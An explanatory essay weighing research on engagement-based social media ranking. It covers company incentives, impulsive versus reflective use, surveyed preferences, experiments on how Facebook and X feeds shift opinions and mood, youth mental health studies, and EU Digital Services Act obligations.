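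That explanation is less convincing once staff have reported the error. A company that only wanted to correct its mistakes should correct them at about the same speed whether or not doing so helps growth. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified eleven countries where it was relying less on MSI and showing more video, which Zuckerberg had described as worse for well-being. The researcher warned about outrage in November 2018, but Facebook didn't make its first substantial repair to downstream points until about a year and a half later, and then only for two subjects. Part of the delay may be innocent, since it is much easier to count missing users than to establish that a feed has made people angrier. But that difficulty cannot explain the "bad for the world" experiment, in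 which the team had measured the benefit and chose a weaker repair because the stronger one reduced use of Facebook.

Leaders did sometimes accept losses. YouTube gave up a fifth of its views. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected a 2017 plan to pay YouTube's video-makers according to engagement, partly because he thought it could narrow what people saw, though another person familiar with the decision blamed the plan's complexity. But views were not YouTube's main target, and Zuckerberg said in 2018 that spending less time on Facebook would be good for the business in the long run. Defenders of the business explanation can always describe a sacrifice as an investment, so they need to say in advance what kind of sacrifice would prove them wrong.

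A complete record of the changes a company tested would be the best evidence. Haugen and the lawyers in the YouTube cases had reasons to select damaging documents, and companies have reasons to publicise repairs that went well. Suppose an independent researcher could see every tested change that reduced some harm by about the same amount. The company's mistakes would be mostly honest if it adopted 40 of the 50 changes that left use unchanged and 38 of the 50 that reduced use, but not if it adopted only 2 of the 50 that reduced use. The researcher would also need the company's forecasts from the time, because Facebook may have refused to change the "angry" weight for fear of a loss that, it later found, did not occur.

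Comparing organisations would help too. If a public broadcaster with no advertisers ranked its articles by clicks and comments and ended up promoting quarrels, that would show that the measure alone can cause the harm. It also helps to compare one company before and after its incentives change. YouTube knew about Zunger's idea before the advertisers' boycott but acted on it only afterwards, which suggests that money made the difference, although the press had also exposed much worse videos in the meantime.

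The evidence so far suggests that companies choose a bad measure largely by mistake and keep it largely because replacing it looks expensive. If so, they should readily adopt better objectives when they can do so without losing business. The less polarising rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge slightly reduced use of Facebook but not of X, and Facebook's record in 2020 gives little reason to expect it to accept even a small loss voluntarily.

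## Whether people want what engagement ranking shows them

A company could rank its feed purely for profit and still show people what they want. Zuckerberg and Goodrow both defended their companies in court by treating the time people spend on a product as a sign that they value it. If they are right, engagement-based ranking has roughly the right objective, whatever the company's motive. But if people often do things they don't value, even a company with no interest in profit would serve them badly by ranking its feed according to their behaviour.

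### An impulsive self and a reflective one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been the right choice.

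In the model, a user watches a stream of items, such as short videos. The user's reflective self wants a certain number of videos and knows what else it could do with the time. The impulsive self only reacts to the video on the screen. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
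- q is the probability, after each video, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the probability that a video hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) videos. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when a video fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average. These extra videos are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each one costs it W. The averages for a whole session are therefore

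videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose each video is worth 2 to a user, and whatever they would do instead is worth 1. After each video, there is an 80% chance that another would be worth as much, so the user wants five videos on average. The platform then picks videos that are harder to stop watching but no better.

| Chance that a video hooks the user (p) | Videos watched | Value to the user |
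|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a session would leave the user worse off by 4. The reflective self can foresee this, so the user gives up the app. An engineer running A/B tests would see viewing climb steadily and then collapse. Viewing peaks at ten videos, when p is 5/6 and the user gains nothing from the visit.

The platform could also have reached eight videos by making them more worthwhile. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875, the user watches eight videos and gets a value of 8 instead of 2. The session is equally long in both cases, so the platform can't tell from its length whether it has helped or harmed the user.

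Engagement can be a misleading measure even when nobody is acting on impulse. A learner may watch a long series of instructional videos because no short one that would have been enough is available. If v falls to 1.3 and q rises to 0.9, with p still at 0, the user watches ten videos and gets a value of only 3. Chen saw something similar at YouTube, where optimising for watch time produced needlessly longer videos.

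The model shows that behaviour can mislead, but not how often. It partly supports Zuckerberg, because a user who correctly foresees how sessions will go opens the app only when the visit is worth it on balance. That user's regular use shows that the platform is better than nothing, but not that the ranking is good. The model also counts only the reflective self's judgement, so it gives no value to any pleasure in the extra videos. Anyone who thinks unplanned pleasures count will find the losses in the table too large.

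### Paying for a lock on one's own phone

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) tried to measure how much of their use people would rather avoid. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on these apps, starting the next day. They did not require or pay anyone to set a limit, but 89% of the group did. Over twelve weeks, the group used the apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the others. On average, its members were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three more weeks.

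When people set limits on their own use, they give stronger evidence of what they want than when they complain in a survey, because setting a limit is behaviour. Someone who sets a limit in the afternoon and resents it at midnight has revealed two conflicting preferences, and an engineer who wants to follow revealed preferences must choose between them.

The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than people who had received no offer. Using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less, which economists call habit formation. A habit need not be bad, since people can learn to get more out of something, but it makes a lack of self-control more harmful because too much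 use today leads to more tomorrow.

Allcott and colleagues used both results in an economic model to estimate that, without self-control problems, participants would have spent 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a 31% reduction. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. When the study began, about 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

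The 31% figure depends on the model's assumptions and comes from volunteers whom the researchers had guided through setting their limits. The volunteers took part during the pandemic, before short videos became so common. The experiment also measured time on whole apps, including browsers, so it can't show how much of the overuse is due to ranking. People might also overuse a chronological feed.

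A product can also be valuable to people who overuse it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from poor self-control at about $20 billion a year across American users, and cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to those users. However, their participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps. This weakens the concession to Zuckerberg, because people who misjudge their future use may keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

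### What Twitter's ranking added in February 2023

People may want to spend an hour on a feed without wanting the posts it shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by asking 806 American Twitter users about individual tweets. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Many took part more than once, so the analysis covers 1,730 pairs of feeds.

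The researchers had published their hypotheses and methods in advance. The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, with a plus sign where the engagement-based feed scored higher.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | |
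| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 | |
| Reader's opinion of their own side after reading | +0.08 | |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Authors in the engagement-based feed also expressed more sadness (+0.22) and anxiety (+0.23). Readers felt a little more of every emotion the researchers asked about, including happiness (+0.12). Participants judged the anger, partisanship and hostility themselves, and they might misread a tweet by someone they dislike. But the results were similar when the researchers asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions.

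The last row of the table comes from asking participants, "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like" this one? They could answer yes, no or indifferent. With an earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) published the percentages:

| | Engagement-based feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 65% | 63% |
| All tweets: not wanted | 13% | 13% |
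| Political tweets: wanted | 56% | 60% |
| Political tweets: not wanted | 22% | 16% |

Across all tweets, people liked Twitter's selection slightly more than the newest tweets from accounts they followed. For political tweets, they preferred the newest ones, but they still wanted more than half of the political tweets that the ranking picked.

The small gain across all tweets is a problem for the view that time spent measures value. Twitter's own experiments had found that people stayed on the site longer with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. If they stayed longer because they valued that feed much more, their answers should have favoured it by more than two percentage points.

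The comparison has weaknesses. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. People also tend to follow accounts they found through the ranking, so the ranking had partly shaped the chronological feed too, and the audit may understate the ranking's effect over time.

Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, also complicate the comparison. They appeared 1,387 times in the engagement-based feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. The newsletter Platformer alleged that month that Twitter had altered its code to promote him, which he denied. If the allegation was true, some tweets were in the engagement-based feeds because Musk wanted them there, not because the algorithm predicted that users would click on them.

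### A feed made from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to make a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see such tweets, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant didn't want to see them. The feed consisted of the ten tweets with the most points, with ties broken at random.

The feed based on what people said they wanted contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than the engagement-based feed. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents, and less hostile, because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Such a feed may therefore be more pleasant partly because it agrees with people more.

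The researchers greatly reduced this problem with a small change to the ranking rule: when two tweets had the same number of points, they put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. Hostility fell sharply, and readers did not see more from their own side than in the other feeds. Ties were common because each person had only about eighteen different tweets and wanted roughly eleven of them, for ten places. A platform with thousands of candidate posts would have far more ties, so it could avoid more hostility without showing people anything they say they don't want.

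The researchers had not planned this part of the study in advance, and had only a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. People might accept civil tweets from their opponents if the pool contained some. The researchers also knew each participant's answer to every tweet, whereas a platform would have to predict most answers from a few surveys and would sometimes be wrong.

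### X since the audit

Twitter became X in July 2023 and has changed its ranking formula many times since, so the audit describes a feed that no longer exists. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied a later version in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024 they collected feeds from 715 American users and used a language model to label which of the 19 values from the slider experiment each post expressed. They compared each user's own ranking of the values with the values in what the user followed and in what X promoted.

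The values expressed in posts from accounts people followed had a correlation of 0.30 with those people's own values. The values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own, meaning they tended slightly towards the opposite priorities. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study. So people followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but overall X's ranking slightly favoured the posts that shared them less.

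The researchers suspect that replies are the cause. The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well. For Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, so if people were replying to argue, the feed would show them more posts they disagreed with. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of people's reactions, and the researchers had only 961 labelled reactions, which suggests about 65 replies. X has since cut the weight on replies, so the effect may be weaker now.

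People may also want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who cares deeply about nature, for example, may want to read an oil company's post boasting about a new pipeline.

### Young adults choosing the news

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what people aged 18 to 24 click on with what they say they want. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds, from fact-checks to conspiracy theories, and divided ten coins among them according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave far more coins to reliable sources, but while scrolling they had engaged just as much with unreliable sources as with reliable ones.

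The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers selected the final sample of 20 people for having one and excluded four who did not. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. Someone only had to react to an unreliable post after giving that kind of post one coin or none, and an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

One participant interviewed by Kim and colleagues had liked a single conspiracy theory post and then received a flood of similar ones. The researchers also asked participants to design a news feed from 15 posts for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The resulting feeds favoured trustworthy sources and were less similar to a feed ordered by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds were.

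These feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement-ordered one, whereas the feed made from Twitter users' answers had fewer tweets from political opponents than Twitter's own feed. This may be because the Twitter users were choosing for themselves, while the young adults were choosing for someone else, from posts that the researchers had deliberately balanced. People may think a good feed should include both sides without wanting to read both sides themselves.

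### What surveys get wrong

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over surveys because people have nothing at stake when they answer, so their answers may not predict what they will do. People may also say what they think they should, or what they think the researcher wants to hear. Kim and colleagues used invented people partly to avoid this, since nobody had to defend their own habits. But asking someone to design a feed around values strongly encourages them to give a respectable answer.

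People can be wrong about themselves even when they answer honestly. The users whom Epstein and colleagues studied thought that X's ranking mildly favoured their values, but on average it did the opposite. In the slider experiment, many people failed to recognise the feed they had designed. Students in the collective-trap experiment gave survey answers about Instagram that didn't match the prices they named. People may also know that they enjoyed a video without knowing whether they liked it for the joke, the music or the presenter's face. Asking people to explain their choices is therefore less reliable than asking them to judge a particular post.

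Participants in the Twitter audit did judge the tweets, but the question they were asked was vague. Someone who is glad to have read about an earthquake may not want more tweets "like" that one, and it is hard to know how they would answer. A less convincing explanation for the results is that participants gave the answers they thought they should. If they had, they would presumably have rejected tweets that attacked their opponents, but such attacks were as common in the feed made from their answers as in Twitter's own.

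Companies also have some evidence that survey answers contain information. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in the ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. Answers that reflected only noise or politeness would not have this effect.

Behaviour is an imperfect measure of what people want, even when they aren't acting on impulse. Lerman describes an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that did well early moved up the list, and more people downloaded them because they were near the top. Different songs became hits in identical groups, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. A platform that treated the downloads as a sign of what people valued would mostly have been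 measuring the effect of its own ranking.

### An experiment that would settle it

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could find out whether users value what it shows them by asking how worthwhile a session was and checking whether long sessions score better or worse than short ones. The platform could also insert a pause into the feed. Someone who still wants more videos will carry on, while someone who was only hooked is likely to leave. If many people leave, the videos are probably better at keeping people watching than at giving them something they value.

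To settle the matter, people would need to use both kinds of feed and then choose between them. A platform could give each user a month of engagement-based ranking and a month of ranking by predicted survey answers, in random order and without labels, and then let them pick one for the next three months. That choice, and any later change, would take effect the following day, so that nobody could switch feeds on impulse. Allcott and colleagues similarly made some participants wait up to twenty minutes before they could extend a limit. The platform could also offer users random sums to accept the feed they had not picked, so that they would lose something by answering carelessly or by picking a feed only because it seemed respectable.

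With a random sample of 2,400 users, the platform could measure the share choosing each feed to within about two percentage points. If people spent longer on the engagement-based feed and chose it in advance, Zuckerberg's assumption would be right for them. If they spent longer on it but chose the feed based on survey answers, their behaviour would have been a poor guide to what they valued. If they chose the survey-based feed but asked day after day to switch back, their survey answers would have reflected the preferences they hoped to have.

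Some participants in the 2020 experiment lost almost no time to poor self-control, while others lost more than an hour and a half a day, so a single default is unlikely to suit all users.

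## Whether ranking changes what people think and how they feel

Letting people try two feeds for a month each and then pick one is a fair test only if the feeds don't change their tastes. Suppose a month of angry politics gives someone a taste for it. They then choose the angry feed and sincerely report that they are happy with it. Their satisfaction can't justify the feed, because the feed helped produce it. Otherwise, any system could be justified by changing people until they liked it.

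Changing people's tastes is not always wrong. A good music teacher does it, and many pupils are grateful later. The pupils know the lessons are meant to change them, and the teacher can explain why. But an engagement-based feed could change people's tastes without anyone at the company having decided which tastes are worth having.

### A system that gains by changing its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that developers who choose a recommender system also choose how to influence its users, whether they mean to or not. The usual performance measures don't capture this influence. A system could completely replace someone's preferences and still score well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

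The risk that ranking will change people's tastes is greater when developers train a system to maximise long-term engagement instead of the next click. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them, so the system can increase engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users. They represented each taste as a direction on a circle, and users got more from items whose directions were closer to their own. Users with some tastes behaved more predictably, which made them more profitable to serve. The researchers then scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

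| What the system maximised | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores, over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-term engagement scored highest of the three on users' current tastes, but slightly below zero on the tastes they started with. The system in the last row got somewhat less engagement but scored far higher on users' original tastes.

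The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice. Random recommendations are also only a crude approximation of having no recommender system, and the researchers accept that a system should not try to keep people's tastes from changing. The simulation therefore shows that manipulation could go unnoticed in engagement figures, but not that real feeds manipulate people. To find out what real feeds do, researchers have to experiment with changing them. They have mostly measured the effects on political opinions and mood, not tastes.

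### Turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known of these experiments was part of a partnership between Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users either to keep the ranked feed or to switch to a chronological one for three months.

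The change greatly affected what people saw and did. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their opinions on political issues, feelings about the two parties and political knowledge did not change significantly.

Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no effect on polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The other experiment removed reshared posts, which reduced the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

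These results are strong evidence against the idea that ranking quickly and noticeably changes each user's politics, but weaker evidence against small effects. The chronological-feed experiment could reliably detect a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations, so it could have missed the average effect of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which was slightly smaller.

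It also changed individuals' feeds, while their friends and the politicians they followed carried on as before. As Milli and colleagues point out, this leaves out any effect ranking has by rewarding people for posting certain things.

The ranked feed used for comparison was unusual too. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) note in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. In separate data, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The emergency changes may explain a good part of that gap, although the two teams defined untrustworthy content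 differently and the exact timing of most of the changes isn't public. People who kept the ranked feed probably saw less untrustworthy content than usual, so the experiment did not quite test Facebook's normal ranking.

### Turning the ranking on at X

Most people in the Meta experiment had used a ranked feed for years. Removing it could show whether its effects wear off, but not how it had affected them when they first used it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both introducing and removing a ranked feed, without X's cooperation.

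In July 2023, researchers surveyed active American users of X. About 76% used the ranked "For you" feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

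This amounted to two experiments, one among people who started with the chronological feed and one among people who started with the ranked feed. In each, the researchers compared those who switched to the other feed with those who stayed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
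| Belief that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant. For example, 25.2% of those who switched it on called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Switching the ranking on changed people's views on current issues, but not which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. None of the effects of switching it off are statistically significant.

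To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one. Posts by political activists rose from 22% to 27%, while posts by news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. People who switched the ranking on also became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched it on.

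### Why switching off undoes so little

An account someone follows stays in their feed after they turn the ranking off. For example, a user might follow 40 accounts, including four activists they found through the ranked feed. If each activist posts ten times a day and each of the other 36 accounts posts once, the activists supply 40 of the 76 daily posts in a chronological feed.

The Meta and X results can both be true. Turning the ranking off did not change political attitudes on either platform, but only the X experiment also turned it on for people who had not been using it. The platforms also differ. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, whereas by one estimate politics made up about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020. Even if the researchers had been able to turn on Facebook's ranking for new users, it might have affected their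 politics much less than X's did.

The results may also reflect who started with each feed. People who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out that people who want control over their feed react differently when they lose it.

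The contrast between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off is unlikely to be due to chance. The group that started with the ranked feed was three times as large, so a reversal as big as the original shift would have been easy to detect. The size of that shift is much less certain. The estimate for all views combined comes from about 1,200 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate or nearly twice as large. The evidence on followed accounts comes from only 556 of those people. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving, but the sample is too small to establish this.

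The participants were also regular users in one country in 2023. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the study can't show how the ranking algorithm would affect new users, and that X keeps changing the algorithm.

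The shift could have happened without anyone at X intending it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the ranking promotes engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be conservative. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Earlier research had found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment can't rule out a deliberate preference for conservative posts, but if Quattrociocchi is right, some people's opinions about a war changed as a side effect of a system built to hold their attention.

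The change in followed accounts also resembles the preference shift that Carroll and colleagues describe. The ranking had influenced which accounts people chose to follow, so those choices are a less reliable sign of what they want than they seem. An off switch lets people stop the ranking but does not undo its earlier effects. This is a reason to prefer Quiggin's opt-in rule for ranked feeds, provided that new users would react as the people in this experiment did.

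### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching from one feed to another changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed only one kind of post in the feed. *Science* published the study in 2025.

The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

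Participants used an unchanged feed for three days, and then the researchers ran two parallel experiments for a week. In one, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In the other, they inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised the number by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished.

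Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more ended it 2.5 points cooler than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in how Americans feel towards the other party. Both intervals nearly include zero, so the effects could be very small. But the two experiments had different participants and moved feelings in opposite directions, which is what we would expect if hostile posts were the cause.

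The posts also affected people's moods. In short surveys that the extension placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale and 4 points less sad, and people who saw more were angrier and sadder by similar amounts. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. The changes to the feed had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts, so X could perhaps make such a change without much harm to its business.

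Gauthier and colleagues found that switching feeds had no effect on feelings towards the other party, but both feeds they compared could contain plenty of hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues, who did find an effect, removed nearly all such posts from view. The two results are compatible if hostile posts affect these feelings but switching feeds changes users' exposure to them too little to have an effect.

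Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led them not to delete anything from the feeds. But about three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. That makes the results more trustworthy, since people who don't know what has changed can't easily give the answers the researchers hope for. It also shows how a company, even one that only wanted to reduce hatred, could change how millions of users feel about their opponents without those users knowing.

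### The dispute over young people's mental health

Neither the X experiment nor the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found that changing the ranking significantly affected well-being. But the participants were adults, and the most heated debate is about teenagers. In the X experiment, the average age was about 50.

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, a leading sceptic, writes in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (2026) that time on social media has "basically zero" value for predicting young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. He thinks recent American jury decisions on the matter lack good scientific support. Cotton and Gleeson, in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (2026), also think the link between time spent and mental health is weak.

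Other simple measures of social media use also explain little of the difference in how people feel. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026) reports on 365 adolescents with an average age of nearly 13. Those who had used social media had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, as did those who had started younger. But each measure explained only 1% to 5% of the variation in symptoms, and unhappy children may turn to social media earlier.

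Compulsive use of social media may be a better thing to measure than time spent on it. A teenager who chats with friends for two hours a day may be in a very different position from one who spends the same time trying to stop. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that followed more than 11,000 American adolescents for five years. The study suggests that compulsive use and depressive symptoms can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, with no similar cycle for anxiety. But the study was observational, so something else, such as trouble at home, could have caused both the compulsive use and the depressive symptoms.

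Experiments avoid this difficulty, and a recent set supports the sceptics. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports four experiments in which researchers told young adults to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Across more than 870 people, the limits did not improve mental health. But most of those given a limit exceeded it, so the experiments tested the effect of telling people to cut down more than the effect of cutting down. A critic of addictive design would also ask why so many people exceeded their limits.

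By contrast, *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total. Reducing or giving up social media lowered depressive symptoms by about 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41), after adjustment for journals' tendency to publish positive results. However, the trials were small, averaging about 150 participants, and participants knew they were cutting back, so they may have expected to feel better.

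*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger improvement, with young adults' depressive symptoms falling by about 25% during a week away from social media. But this was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, so some participants might have improved anyway.

The largest experiment found much smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. They paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the others to do so for one week, so that everyone experienced leaving. They then asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

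The longer break improved these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. By comparison, a typical psychological treatment improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, and a different index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022.

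These averages may hide larger effects on some people. Women aged 18 to 24 seemed to benefit most from leaving Instagram, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. People over 35 benefited most from leaving Facebook, which does not fit the idea that the young are uniquely vulnerable. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with its substitutes and would have missed any harm they share.

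*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) found that people who deactivated Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election felt better but knew less about politics.

Together, the trials make it likely that a break from social media slightly improves the average adult's mood, and possible that it does more for some young women. They provide much less evidence about design, because someone who deactivates Instagram loses its photographs, comparisons with other people's lives and messages from friends along with its ranking. Allcott and colleagues cite research which found that Facebook's arrival on college campuses in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, so its ranking can't have been the cause.

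Evidence about children is even thinner. According to *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* (2026), the plan for a new trial, many earlier trials were short and relatively few included anyone under 18. They also assigned people individually, so their results may not show what would happen if a whole society cut back. The prices that students put on quitting TikTok suggest that leaving alone may feel worse than leaving together. The new trial will assign groups of young people together. But it will reduce several kinds of screen use at once, so even a large benefit would not show whether ranking had caused the harm.

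## What European law requires of ranking and addictive design

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to look for and reduce risks that their ranking may create. This duty applies even if nobody has proved how much harm the average user suffers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have recently passed that threshold, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

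On 6 November 2026 the Commission used the act to challenge how TikTok ranks videos. Five days later it proposed a separate law on addictive design, meaning features such as infinite scroll and autoplay that prolong use beyond what the user intended. The TikTok findings are preliminary and the new law is only a proposal, so neither has yet forced a company to change what its feed optimises for.

### Four duties under the Digital Services Act

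| Article | What the company must do | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Disclose the main criteria behind its ranking | The criteria and their weights |
| 34 | Assess the risks its systems create | How to define and rate each risk |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Which measures to try first |
| 38 | Offer a version of the feed that does not use profiling | What that version ranks by, and whether it is the default |

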